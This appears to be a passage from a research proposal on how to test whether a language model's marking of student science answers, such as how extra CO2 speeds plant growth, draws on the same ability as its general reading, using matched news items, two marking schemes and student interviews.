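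Researchers could test whether scoring and general reading draw on the same ability by leaving the same step out of an ordinary text. For example, a short news item could report that CO2 levels have risen and that forests are growing faster as a result. Without mentioning the gap, researchers could ask the model to explain the item, and then ask it directly how CO2 affects growth. If the third premise is right, the model should withhold credit from students mainly for the steps that it also fails to supply in the news item. If it explains photosynthesis correctly there but still withholds the mark, the problem is in scoring.

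Comparing steps within one model is a better test than comparing models with each other. Newer models tend to be better at many things, so scores on two tasks could rise together even if the tasks don't require any particular ability in common.

The test should also use two marking schemes, one that accepts implied steps and one that requires students to state them. A model that gives the same marks under both is not applying the scheme, and clearer instructions might improve its marking more than better reasoning would.

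Even the experts can only guess what a student meant by the short answer. So at least some of the answers should come from real students, and researchers should ask those students soon afterwards how the extra CO2 makes plants grow. A student who then describes photosynthesis probably had it in mind, although the question may have prompted the thought. With enough interviews, researchers could check the experts' scores as well as the model's.
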